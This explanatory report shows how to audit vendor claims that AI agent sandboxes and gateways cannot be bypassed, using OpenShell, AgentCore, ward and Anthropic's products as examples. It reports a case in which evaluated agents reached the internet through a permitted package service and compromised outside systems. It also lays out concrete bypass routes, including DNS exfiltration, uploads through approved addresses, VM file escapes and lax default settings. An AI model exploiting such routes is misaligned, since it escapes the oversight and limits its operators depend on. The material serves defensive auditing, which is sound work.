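# Verifying vendor claims that AI containment cannot be bypassed

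## What it means to say containment cannot be bypassed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run programs, change files and contact other computers. Containment means technical limits on what such an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. Training a model to behave well is not containment, because it only shapes what the model tends to do. Asking a person to approve each action is a weak limit in practice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts from the company's own coding agent.

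Vendors of runtimes, sandboxes and gateways for AI agents often say that an agent cannot get around their controls. Security engineers call a control non-bypassable when every relevant action has to pass through it. The term leaves out most of what a buyer or auditor would need to check the claim.

### The layers around one agent

Suppose an agent writes a retailer's monthly sales report. It runs Python code, installs a charting package from a software registry, and calls a cloud tool that queries the sales database. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a rented server. The database password stays on a gateway, a service that checks the agent's requests to outside tools and forwards the ones it allows.

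Suppose the code now sends a query to the cloud tool. To send network traffic or open a file, a running program (a process) has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a request called a system call. The first layer of containment limits which of these requests the process can make. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual Linux tools for this. Control groups cap processor and memory use, namespaces hide other processes and network interfaces, and the seccomp filter rejects system calls outside a permitted set. Tight filters break software, because a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A filter loose enough for an agent that installs packages at will therefore leaves much of the kernel exposed.

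The container runtime applies these limits. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel and rely on it to keep them apart from everything else. A runtime such as runc creates the container and starts the agent's code inside it. Mistakes at this stage take effect before the agent has done anything. For example, the developers of gVisor, an alternative runtime, say that a flaw in the software that manages containers could cause a container to start without gVisor.

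In an ordinary container, the system call goes straight to the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which presents a design for running agents on shared clusters, points out that a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough for an escape. gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the application and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program, reimplements the Linux system calls in a memory-safe language, and never passes a call through to the host unchanged. It does make a restricted set of host calls of its own, so an attacker has to defeat the Sentry and then the host kernel.

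A microVM gives the agent its own Linux kernel inside a small virtual machine. It is designed on the assumption that the agent may take full control of that kernel. Hardware features and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, isolate it from the host's kernel. Amazon's Firecracker monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million in the older and more general QEMU. Containment also depends on KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel with another 120,000 lines, and on the host code that handles scheduling and disk access.

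The three are hard to rank. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but in gVisor's *Security Model* they also warn against assuming that virtualization hardware by itself makes a system more secure, because much depends on what the host exposes to the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats ordinary containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how microVMs compare with Apple's built-in sandbox, which, like containers, shares a kernel. That comparison depends on the threat model, meaning who or what the control must withstand and what abilities and access that adversary has.

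Once the query leaves the sandbox as network traffic, a network policy decides which destinations it may reach. gVisor does not supply this separate control. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, a policy has no effect unless an installed network plugin enforces it, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. Traffic between a container group and the machine it runs on is always allowed, whatever addresses the policy lists.

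The query finally reaches the gateway, which checks the tool and the arguments, adds the password, and forwards the request. Gateways tend to be newer and less tested than the layers beneath them. Anthropic's engineers report that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been reliable across their products, and that the part that failed was a proxy they wrote themselves.

### The reference monitor

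The standard for judging such an arrangement dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It asked a panel how to stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs, which is close to the position of an agent running code. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do.

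Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, because a check gives no protection if an attacker can alter it. It must always be invoked; if it is switched off for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured. Anderson stated this last requirement more strongly in the study's second volume, saying that the mechanism must be capable of proof.

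Anderson then applied the requirements to a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Lines of code and machine instructions are different units, but by this standard even Firecracker together with KVM is a lot to verify.

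Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the "always invoked" requirement its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It requires a reliable way to identify where each request came from. If a system stores an earlier approval to save time, it must update that record whenever permissions change. Startup has proved to be a gap in agent products. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in its coding agent that let a project folder's contents run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and fixed them by waiting for consent before reading the folder's settings.

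Researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and other institutions restate these principles for agents in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They treat the model as untrusted and place the monitor in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. The monitor can consist of several parts, such as network proxies and tool gateways, as long as together they check every relevant action and cannot be bypassed. For the sales agent, the sandbox, the network policy and the gateway together form the reference monitor, so a vendor who supplies only one of them cannot establish that the whole monitor is impossible to bypass.

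The position of the check also matters. A rule written into the model's instructions reaches the model in the same stream of text as the untrusted data it is supposed to govern, so the data can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, concludes that the monitor has to sit outside the model and also cover every path. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), Dobrin and Chmiel similarly say of their company's product that the control has to be on the only path to an action, not on one the agent can choose whether to use.

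Recent designs often assume part of the standard. *Kairos* (2026) ensures by design that the monitor is always invoked, but only assumes that it is tamperproof and small. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) is unusually explicit that complete mediation is a condition. Its enforcement gate works if every effect passes through it, which depends on how an operator deploys the gate and cannot be guaranteed by any theorem about the gate. The operator can route all tool calls through one point in the code and rely on discipline to keep them there. Scanning the code for stray calls helps, but misses calls chosen at run time and calls inside third-party components. Blocking other routes in the kernel or the network is stronger, but the protection still holds only for the channels that the block covers.

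### Why testing cannot settle the claim

"Cannot be bypassed" means that no action open to the attacker, in any state the system can reach, can get past the control. One successful bypass is enough to disprove the claim. A failed attack rules out only one combination of action and state, and nobody has a full list of the combinations.

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because someone must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Ordinary use provides little evidence, because people doing their normal work rarely attempt unauthorized access. Anderson wrote that when the "tiger teams" hired by the military to break into its computers succeeded, the owner learned of a flaw, but when they failed, the system's security remained unknown.

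Passing a large number of tests does not show that containment cannot be bypassed. Dobrin and Chmiel report 6,240 authorization requests in an adversarial campaign with no successful bypass. If those requests were independent random draws from everything a real agent might try, zero failures would put the true failure rate below about 3/6,240, or 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker looking for a gap does not choose requests at random, and can use a gap every time after finding it. The campaign is decent evidence that the product refuses the kinds of request it was built to refuse, but it provides little evidence about routes the testers did not think of.

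Listing the routes can reveal more than attacking them. Son (2026) first reported in *Governed MCP* that a gateway built into an experimental operating system covered 100% of 123 paths from agent to system. A rebuilt harness then enumerated 59 paths, six of which reached protected resources without passing through the gateway. Son disclosed the gap and narrowed the claim. An enumeration can still miss routes, and Son's covers only one operating system's interfaces. Mathematical proof can cover every case, but only for a model of the system and under stated assumptions.

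### A form that someone can check

A universal claim becomes useful when it is clear what would count as a counterexample. Anderson's advice was to define first what threats a system is to be secure against, and the second volume specified a secure system by its use, its environment, the threat and the authorizations it had to enforce. For containment products today, five things need naming: the protected asset, the boundary, the threat model, the configuration and the version. They fit in one sentence:

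> Against [threat model], [boundary] prevents access to [protected asset] when the system runs in [configuration] at [version].

For the sales agent it might read:

> The gVisor sandbox, network policy and gateway together prevent an agent from reading the database password, even if the agent controls all the code in its sandbox. This claim assumes that the agent has no help from an administrator and cannot exploit processor side channels. It applies when the Kubernetes cluster runs with the attached runtime, network and gateway settings, and with the exact builds of gVisor, Linux, Kubernetes, the network plugin and the gateway on the attached list.

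A side channel here is an information leak through the physical behaviour of shared hardware, such as timing. gVisor's developers state that it does not generally protect against side channels, so a vendor that relies on gVisor has to exclude them from its claim or name another component that protects against them.

| Slot | In the example | A change that takes the system outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
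| Protected asset | The database password | The concern shifts to the sales records themselves |
| Boundary | Sandbox, network policy and gateway together | The agent gains a second tool that does not use the gateway |
| Threat model | Hostile code in the sandbox, no administrator's help, no side channels | An administrator's account falls into the attacker's hands |
| Configuration | The attached settings | Someone moves the agent to a cluster with no network plugin |
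| Version | The listed builds | An update replaces the gateway |

Once the slots are filled in, an auditor knows where to look, and both sides know in advance which discoveries would refute the statement. The statement is still universal, though, and filling in the slots does not make it true. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, also fixes the scope before the evaluation.

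A vendor can also abuse this form by narrowing almost any claim until it is safe to make, most easily in the threat model. Dobrin and Chmiel openly list their exclusions, which include attacks that overwhelm the control with traffic, leaks through patterns of allowed and denied requests, and misuse of the signing key by the operator's own staff. They also assume that the machine hosting the agent is trustworthy. These exclusions are reasonable for some buyers, but they leave out the main threat for a bank that worries most about its own employees.

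### Breaking, going around, and permitted harm

Reports of "sandbox escapes" mix together three different failures, and the remedy for one of them does little for the others.

An agent breaks the boundary when it exploits a flaw in a component that is supposed to enforce that boundary, such as a bug in the host kernel under an ordinary container or in a microVM's monitor. This usually gives the agent control of the host. The fix is a patch or a stronger type of sandbox.

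An agent goes around the boundary when it reaches the asset by a route that does not pass through the check, even though every enforcing component works as built. gVisor's developers note that an attacker does not need to break a container if a vulnerable service on the host is reachable over the network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI was evaluating agents with some model-level safeguards turned off. The network rules blocked direct connections to the internet but allowed a shared service for fetching software packages, which could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The agents used this service to reach the internet and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reaching a forbidden destination through a permitted intermediate service is called transitive access. Closing this route required restricting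 what the package service could do, because patching the sandbox would have left it open.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in 1975. To determine whether a user named O'Hara can access file X, one must check O'Hara's permissions and also whether O'Hara can change those permissions, or change who is allowed to change them, and so on. For the sales agent, the equivalent check is whether it holds any credential that would let it edit the network policy.

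Permitted harm is damage an agent does using only the access it has been given. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to function. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The network control allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials, and its engineers now think of approving an address as granting access to everything reachable there. The sales agent could do comparable damage without exposing the database password, by sending misleading queries or putting customers' details in the report.

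Which of these labels fits an event depends on the claim being tested. The upload was consistent with the claim that Cowork contacts only approved addresses, but it was a bypass of the claim that documents in the user's folder cannot reach a stranger's account, which it showed to be false.

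## What vendors promise and under what conditions

For a new product, the vendor's own documents may be the only public evidence that its containment works. The broadest promises are usually in announcements and blog posts. The conditions tend to be further down the same page, or in guides and reference pages that a buyer may never open. By reading a promise alongside its conditions, a buyer can often learn what it covers before running any tests.

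### Three claims in the same form

NVIDIA publishes OpenShell, an open-source runtime that puts each agent in its own sandbox and checks its actions against a policy. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement that the agent "cannot override policies, or leak credentials or private data, even if compromised". It had made the first part of that promise by 23 March 2026, when Dicki (2026) repeated it in *NVIDIA OpenShell Brings Security Sandbox to Autonomous AI Agents*.

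AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a set of services for running agents called AgentCore. One of them, AgentCore Gateway, forwards an agent's requests to tools, and another, Policy, decides which requests the gateway lets through. The claim in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which the site AWS News lists under 20 May 2026, is that this gives customers "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent". (An LLM is a large language model.)

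The security company CrowdStrike uses a tool called ward to confine the agents in its own hacking experiments. CrowdStrike's post *Secure Agent Harness Execution* lists "No escape by construction" as a feature. The post is undated but includes an invitation to the company's 2026 conference.

The table puts each claim into the five-part form.

| Slot | OpenShell | AgentCore Policy | ward |
|---|---|---|---|
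| Protected asset | Stated: policies, credentials, private data | Implied: the tools behind the gateway | Stated: files, network destinations and credentials the agent does not need |
| Boundary | Stated: sandbox, policy engine and gateway | Stated: a gateway with a policy attached | Stated: the operating system's file controls and a proxy |
| Threat model | Partly stated: a "compromised" agent | Partly stated: a model that errs or that an attacker manipulates | Stated, with kernel exploits excluded further down the page |
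| Configuration | Mostly in a separate guide | Further up and down the same page | Further down the same page |
| Version | Omitted; "early preview" | Omitted; AWS runs the service | Omitted |

### Why the control sits outside the agent

In all three products, something other than the agent enforces the agent's limits. NVIDIA calls this out-of-process policy enforcement and compares it to a web browser, which keeps its tabs separate and checks permissions itself. AWS argues that an attacker's text can get past a model's instructions and its safety training. It considers checks written into the agent's own code sturdier, but says they become hard to audit once they are scattered across many tools.

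The argument for controls outside the model is sound, within limits. A classifier, a second model that screens text for signs of attack, will miss some attacks, and an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. A proxy that allows only listed addresses blocks all others, however persuasive the text is. Outside controls therefore remove a class of failure that prompts and classifiers leave open, although the list can be wrong and the proxy can have bugs.

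AWS overstates one part of its argument. Its gateway hides any tool that the policy would always refuse, and AWS writes that a model cannot try to use a tool it does not know exists. But a model could guess the tool's name or read it in a document that an attacker planted. The gateway would still refuse the request, so the protection comes from the refusal rather than from hiding the tool.

A second point in NVIDIA's favour is that, as the company notes, OpenShell's enforcement code and default policy are public. A compliance team or other outsider can examine the rules and how the software applies them, and so check a promise about the design without relying on the vendor's description. But public code does not show which build a customer is running, or that anyone competent has read it.

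Trend Micro, another security vendor, called OpenShell's design "a genuine architectural win" but objected that it does not inspect messages between agents and cannot stop a compromised agent from misleading the agents that depend on it. NVIDIA has since described a supervisor that can apply rules to requests in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools. An operator can use these rules to allow a read and block a write. The rules do not help when a permitted message contains false information, so part of Trend Micro's objection still stands.

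### What the customer has to set up

According to NVIDIA's announcement, data cannot leave the sandbox unless the policy allows it. Almost any useful agent needs at least one allowed destination, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes each one as a possible route for leaks. An agent could send files, credentials or its conversation history there. OpenShell limits the damage by keeping the model provider's key outside the sandbox, but the promise that a compromised agent cannot leak private data holds only for destinations the policy does not allow. The sales agent from the previous section could still send data to the software registry and the cloud tool.

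OpenShell's defaults weaken the promise further. When an operator approves a destination without naming its protocol, the proxy checks the address, the port and the program making the connection, then relays the traffic without reading it. When the operator does name the protocol and writes rules for individual requests, the proxy by default logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to check the rules, then switching to blocking.

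OpenShell relies on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, to restrict which files a process can open. On a kernel without Landlock, OpenShell by default starts the sandbox without these restrictions and records a high-severity warning. A stricter setting prevents the sandbox from starting on such a kernel.

If a customer leaves the request rules in logging mode, the agent can delete records even when the rules forbid it. The agent would not have changed the policy, which only called for a log entry, so NVIDIA's claim that the agent "cannot override policies" would still be literally true, though few buyers would read it that way.

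AWS's main condition, stated in the same post as the claim, is that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. The reasoning is that a model can act on the world only through an orchestrator, a program that reads its output and calls the tools. But the orchestrator, and any code the agent runs, may have other ways to call a tool. If the sales agent's Python code could open its own connection to the database, that traffic would never reach the gateway and no policy would apply to it. The customer has to close those other routes. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product's technical documentation, describes the benefit more carefully than the blog post does, as "reducing the risk of policy bypass through agent manipulation".

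A request can also pass through the checkpoint and still do harm. One of AWS's sample policies gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The policy rejects quantities below 50 but cannot verify that the reported quantity is true, so a mistaken or manipulated model can obtain the discount for a smaller order unless the discount tool checks the actual order.

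Policies are also easy to get wrong. In another of AWS's examples, an edit adds a condition that makes the policy look stricter, but the new policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one would have blocked. AWS supplies a tool that detects such changes by mathematically analyzing the policies, which customers write in a language called Cedar.

CrowdStrike says that it never deploys ward alone. It surrounds ward with six other layers, including a virtual machine, containers and a restricted network, but says that some may be inactive in a given experiment. Anyone judging a particular run would need to know which layers were active.

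Under the heading "No escape by construction", CrowdStrike claims only that once ward has confined a process, neither the agent nor its harness (the software that runs the agent) can widen that process's permissions. But the same page lists requests to widen ward's policy during a run among the actions a human may approve. Both statements could be true if approval starts a new process with broader permissions, but CrowdStrike does not explain how approval works.

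### Which attackers the claims cover

Of the three vendors, CrowdStrike describes its adversary most fully. It assumes a capable and persistent agent whose bad behaviour may come from the model, planted instructions or a defect in the harness. It lists seven kinds of escape, including credential theft and runaway spending. It also says that ward is "not kernel-exploit-proof" and that the containers and the virtual machine must handle that threat.

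That admission also weakens its claim that each layer has "an independent failure mode". On Linux, ward relies on the kernel to enforce its limits, and ordinary containers in the same virtual machine share that kernel. A single kernel flaw could defeat both layers, leaving the virtual machine and the network controls. Those are serious obstacles, but fewer than a count of seven suggests. CrowdStrike also calls exfiltration "impossible" at the network layer, even though that layer allows traffic to the model provider and other approved destinations. Anthropic's Cowork agent leaked a user's files through an approved address of this kind.

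As evidence, CrowdStrike reports that none of its attacking agents has yet escaped its sandbox. The company does not say how many runs that covers, which models it used or how long the agents had, so the result is hard to assess.

NVIDIA's "even if compromised" is vaguer, because it could mean that planted text has taken over the agent's goals or that hostile code in its sandbox is attacking the kernel. For the second case, OpenShell has an extra defence on Kubernetes, off by default, that limits an attacker who escapes the container to an ordinary user's rights on the host. NVIDIA makes a stronger promise for BlueField, a separate processor that runs network security functions away from the host. It says attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the protection even if the host is compromised. That promise does not cover OpenShell's proxy on its own, because the proxy runs on the host.

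AWS names only the model as the adversary. Its claim does not cover a person with stolen administrator credentials, who could rewrite the policy or detach it from the gateway.

### Which version the claim describes

None of the three claims specifies a version. NVIDIA's announcement describes OpenShell as an early preview, and in a copy of the project's introductory file, NVIDIA calls it "alpha software", built so far for "one developer, one environment, one gateway". Under the terms attached to its documentation, NVIDIA provides the software "AS IS", without any warranty. Such terms are common and do not make the security claim false. Whether a vendor must be able to substantiate its advertising is a separate legal question.

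A claim about a cloud service has to be tied to a date instead of a version, because the customer cannot hold the version fixed. In a security bulletin, AWS (2026) reported that a missing input check in AgentCore's harness let callers trigger tools that the customer had configured for the agent. AWS had fixed the problem on its own servers by 31 July 2026, and customers did not need to do anything. A statement about which requests could trigger those tools might therefore be false in July and true in August, even if the customer's settings stayed the same.

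### The wording of AgentCore's Sandbox mode

AgentCore also includes Code Interpreter, which runs code that agents write. Customers choose how much network access the code gets. AWS originally described the most restrictive option, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access". This description names a boundary and rules out all outside contact, but gives no threat model or version. *Resource and session management*, an AWS documentation page from September 2025, described all of AgentCore as still in preview and "subject to change".

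The launch post, which survives in HKU SPACE's repost, *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, also used the phrase "complete isolation", but there it referred to isolation from other workloads and from AWS's infrastructure. A sandbox can keep customers apart and still let data out to the internet.

On 1 September 2025 the security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS that code in Sandbox mode could still make name lookups, the queries that turn a name such as example.com into a network address. These lookups could carry data out of the sandbox. AWS deployed a fix in November, but withdrew it within days because of "other factors" and said it was working on a better one. In December AWS told BeyondTrust that it would not fix the behaviour because it was intended. AWS changed the documentation instead, and gave the researcher a $100 gift card. This sequence of events comes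 from a CSO Online article reposted by longform.social.

BeyondTrust (2026) published its findings on 16 March 2026. By then, the documentation described Sandbox mode as having limited external access and allowing name lookups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. The new wording made the claim accurate without tightening the sandbox. Lookups that went around the boundary under the old claim, in the previous section's terms, were now permitted.

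AWS then changed the system as well. In an update dated 22 April 2026, BeyondTrust wrote that AWS had taken further steps after the publicity and that data could no longer leave by this route. This is consistent with the account of Gebala, a cloud engineer, who writes that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reported a similar problem to AWS in November 2025 and that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode by the time Unit 42 published on 7 April. The fix suggests that Sandbox mode could work without the open route that AWS had called intended.

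| Period | AWS's description of Sandbox mode | Could lookups carry data out? |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 2025 | "Complete isolation with no external access" | Yes, except perhaps while the first fix was live |
| From December 2025 | Limited external access, with name lookups allowed | Yes, until AWS's fix in spring 2026 |
| By May 2026 | Limited access to AWS services, including S3 | No, according to BeyondTrust |

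The last row is based on AWS's *Resource management*, which says Sandbox mode has limited network access "to AWS services" and can use S3, Amazon's file storage service. By July, the short description in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* was "limited external network access". Neither passage mentions name lookups, so a customer could not tell from them that AWS had closed that route. The public evidence for the fix comes mainly from outsiders, whose records can also go out of date. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) lists the flaw as unpatched, which would mislead anyone relying on it after April.

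The S3 exception deserves as much attention as the lookups. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* points out that AWS's documentation had shown since the product's release that code in Sandbox mode could reach S3. A careful reader could therefore have refuted "no external access" without running a test, whereas finding the lookups took an experiment. Sonrai also reported that someone outside the sandbox could use S3 to control code inside it. BeyondTrust's April update concerned only the lookups, so it does not settle whether the S3 channel is closed.

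AWS also offers a mode that connects the code to the customer's own private network. An automated AWS compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter set to Sandbox or Public mode. The rule checks only for a private network, so this result does not show that Sandbox is as open as Public. Passing the rule does not prove containment either, because AWS says that private mode needs additional configuration, and Gebala warns that its protection against leaks through lookups depends on the customer's own filtering.

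### What a document review can establish

An auditor can compare a vendor's statements with one another. NVIDIA's page for compliance teams says that one policy file contains all of a sandbox's permissions, with no "environment-dependent rules" beyond it. According to NVIDIA's security guide, however, the limits on file access can lapse on an older kernel, and the proxy handles requests to the language model before it consults the network policy. An auditor who read only the policy file would therefore not know everything the agent can reach. Comparing the documents takes an afternoon and gives the auditor two specific things to check on the running system.

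Earlier copies of a vendor's page can show how its claims have changed. WWT, an NVIDIA partner, reposted an earlier version of the OpenShell announcement, which said the product was for "running autonomous agents such as claws", a nickname for a type of personal agent. NVIDIA's later version broadens this to developing, deploying and governing agents in general. Both versions make the same promise about compromised agents. NVIDIA now recommends the product for more uses, but the edit is not evidence that the software became stronger.

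By October 2026 NVIDIA was making a different claim for OpenShell, that "every action passes through policy enforcement". This is a claim of complete mediation. NVIDIA states on the same page that the supervisor can tell a read from a write only in traffic that the operator has configured it to inspect. The claim may well hold if an action means opening a connection, but if each request sent over that connection is an action, it holds only for the configured traffic. NVIDIA also describes a tool that uses formal logic to test whether "modeled permissions" stay within set limits, but the test would not cover a route that is missing from the model.

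Documents cannot prove that the software behaves as described, or that a particular customer has installed it that way. A route the documents don't mention may still be open. A change in wording also doesn't show whether the system changed. AWS once rewrote its description while leaving the lookups open, and its later text did not mention that it had closed them. An auditor who finds a changed claim should keep dated copies of both versions and ask the vendor whether the system changed, when, and what test confirmed it.

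## Checking configuration on each deployment platform

A vendor's documents describe a product in general, but each customer runs it on machines with their own kernels, container runtimes, network plugins and default settings. Different people may manage each layer.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent runtime, uses a proxy to control which addresses an agent may contact and an outer barrier to stop the agent's code from connecting directly. According to NVIDIA, how that barrier is created depends on the platform. With Docker or Podman, two common tools for running containers on a single machine, OpenShell turns off the container's networking. In a virtual machine, it provides no network device. On Kubernetes, it relies on a network policy, which the operator must supply a plugin to enforce. If the plugin doesn't enforce the policy, the barrier is missing, even if the OpenShell version and policy file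 are identical to those on a laptop where it works. The agent would still have to get past OpenShell's other controls.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic contains its Claude models differently in three products. In its chat service, claude.ai, code that the model writes runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files disappear when the session ends, and the code has no access to the user's computer. The main danger is therefore to Anthropic's own systems and to other customers. Most of the security work before launch went into network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that manages the containers.

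Claude Code, the coding agent, runs on the developer's machine and needs access to their files. Anthropic gave it a sandbox that uses operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. It can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the list of approved internet addresses starts empty. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

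That sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. On Windows, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer works inside WSL2, a Linux environment. On Linux, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if a required package is missing, unless someone has configured it to exit instead. Two developers with the same version can therefore have very different protection.

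Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic originally put the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. The agent was supposed to see only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine also hid the agent from the employer's security software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

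### What survives if the agent controls the sandbox

In a claude.ai container, gVisor's substitute kernel and the host's restrictions on that kernel still limit an agent that fully controls the code. In Claude Code, the operating system's limits and a proxy outside the sandbox still restrict a hostile command. But the command shares the developer's kernel, so a single kernel flaw could remove both the file and network limits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends full virtualization, and rates gVisor as better than sharing a kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

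Cowork's virtual machine had six main isolation mechanisms. Two operated outside its kernel and would still work if an agent gained administrator rights inside the machine. The other four depended on that kernel and might fail in that case. Anthropic kept those four minimal because it relied on the outer layers.

In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI showed that the file limit can fail on a Mac. An agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine could read and write files far outside the chosen folder, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. An auditor should also check whether the network limits hold once an agent controls the virtual machine. For example, the proxy that Anthropic added to stop uploads to strangers' accounts is also inside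 the virtual machine.

### What changed when the agent loop moved

The agent loop, or orchestrator, is the program that carries out the model's requests. In Cowork's first design, the loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept code execution in the virtual machine.

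Anthropic says this had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts the code. That is reasonable for code, but the loop also takes other actions. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, from June 2026, says that file reads and writes, web fetches and local tool servers ran directly on the device under the application's permission checks, so the virtual machine no longer contained them. An auditor who tested the network only from inside the virtual machine would have missed web fetches.

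By October the design had changed again. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that the agent loop and the code now run on Anthropic's servers by default, although existing desktop deployments can still run locally. All traffic from the cloud sandbox passes through a proxy outside it, so controlling the sandbox does not give an agent control of the proxy. However, any local file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers, and the desktop application becomes a route from the cloud to the user's device. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg said the move was mainly for the convenience of users, who disliked how much disk space and battery running locally consumed and wanted work to continue after they closed their laptops (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

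### Network policies and kernel features

The standard installation of minikube, a tool for running a small Kubernetes cluster on a laptop, does not support network policies, as minikube's *Network Policy* explains. A developer could write a policy there and watch the agent work normally without learning whether the policy blocks anything.

Even with a working plugin, Kubernetes leaves several gaps. Policies are additive, so one policy can allow a destination that another leaves out. Kubernetes does not define how policies affect some kinds of traffic, such as ping messages, so plugins may handle it differently. If an agent starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, it may run unprotected for a while, and Kubernetes has no way to report when the plugin has applied the policy.

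The stored policy can also differ from what the plugin does. Kubernetes (2021) describes a tool that tries connections among a standard set of container groups and displays the results. The tool exposed a bug, since fixed, in the OVN Kubernetes plugin, which could keep blocking traffic after someone deleted every policy. The bug blocked too much traffic rather than too little, but reading the policies would not have revealed it.

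Landlock, the Linux feature OpenShell uses to restrict file access, offers different restrictions on different kernels. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) lists them by interface version. Version 3 adds limits on truncating files, which can erase their contents. Version 4 adds limits on connections over TCP, which carries most web traffic, and version 10 adds limits on UDP, which carries most name lookups. Landlock also has to be built into the kernel and enabled at startup.

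Salaün advises programs to apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and drop the rest. This makes sense for a developer who wants some protection on every machine, but for an auditor it means that the same program can run normally on two machines and be less restricted on one. Landlock's network rules also specify ports, not hosts, so they cannot enforce a list of permitted services on their own.

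On a Mac with Docker Desktop, Landlock and the system-call filter run inside Docker's Linux virtual machine rather than on the Mac's own kernel, according to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*. An auditor therefore has to check the kernel version inside that virtual machine, because the macOS version doesn't indicate whether Landlock is available.

In May 2026, the *Support Matrix* listed Landlock as "Recommended". By November, OpenShell would not start without version 3 of the Landlock interface, which first appeared in Linux 6.2. By default, OpenShell may still skip an operator's additional file rules if it cannot apply them.

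### One claim on three platforms

Suppose a vendor claims that the sales agent can send traffic only to the software registry and the gateway. The table shows how an auditor might check this for Claude Code on a laptop, a Kubernetes cluster the company runs itself, and a Cowork session in Anthropic's cloud.

| | Laptop | Self-managed Kubernetes cluster | Managed cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the layer | The developer, unless the employer imposes settings; Apple or a Linux distributor supplies the kernel | The company's administrators, who choose the kernel, plugin and policies | Anthropic runs the sandbox and proxy; the customer sets the allowed destinations |
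| What an auditor inspects | The settings in force, the approved addresses and the Claude Code version | The plugin and its version, every policy that applies to the agent, and who can edit them | The customer's network settings, activity logs and dated copies of the documentation |
| Benign test | Ask the agent to contact both services and a third server that the company owns | Try the same connections from a disposable container group with the agent's labels, then repeat without the policy | Ask the agent to try the same connections, then check the third server's log |
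| What stays unseen | The contents of encrypted traffic, and undiscovered kernel flaws | Blocked connections, unless the plugin logs them, and brief gaps at startup | The proxy's code and rules, the kernel, and Anthropic's later changes |

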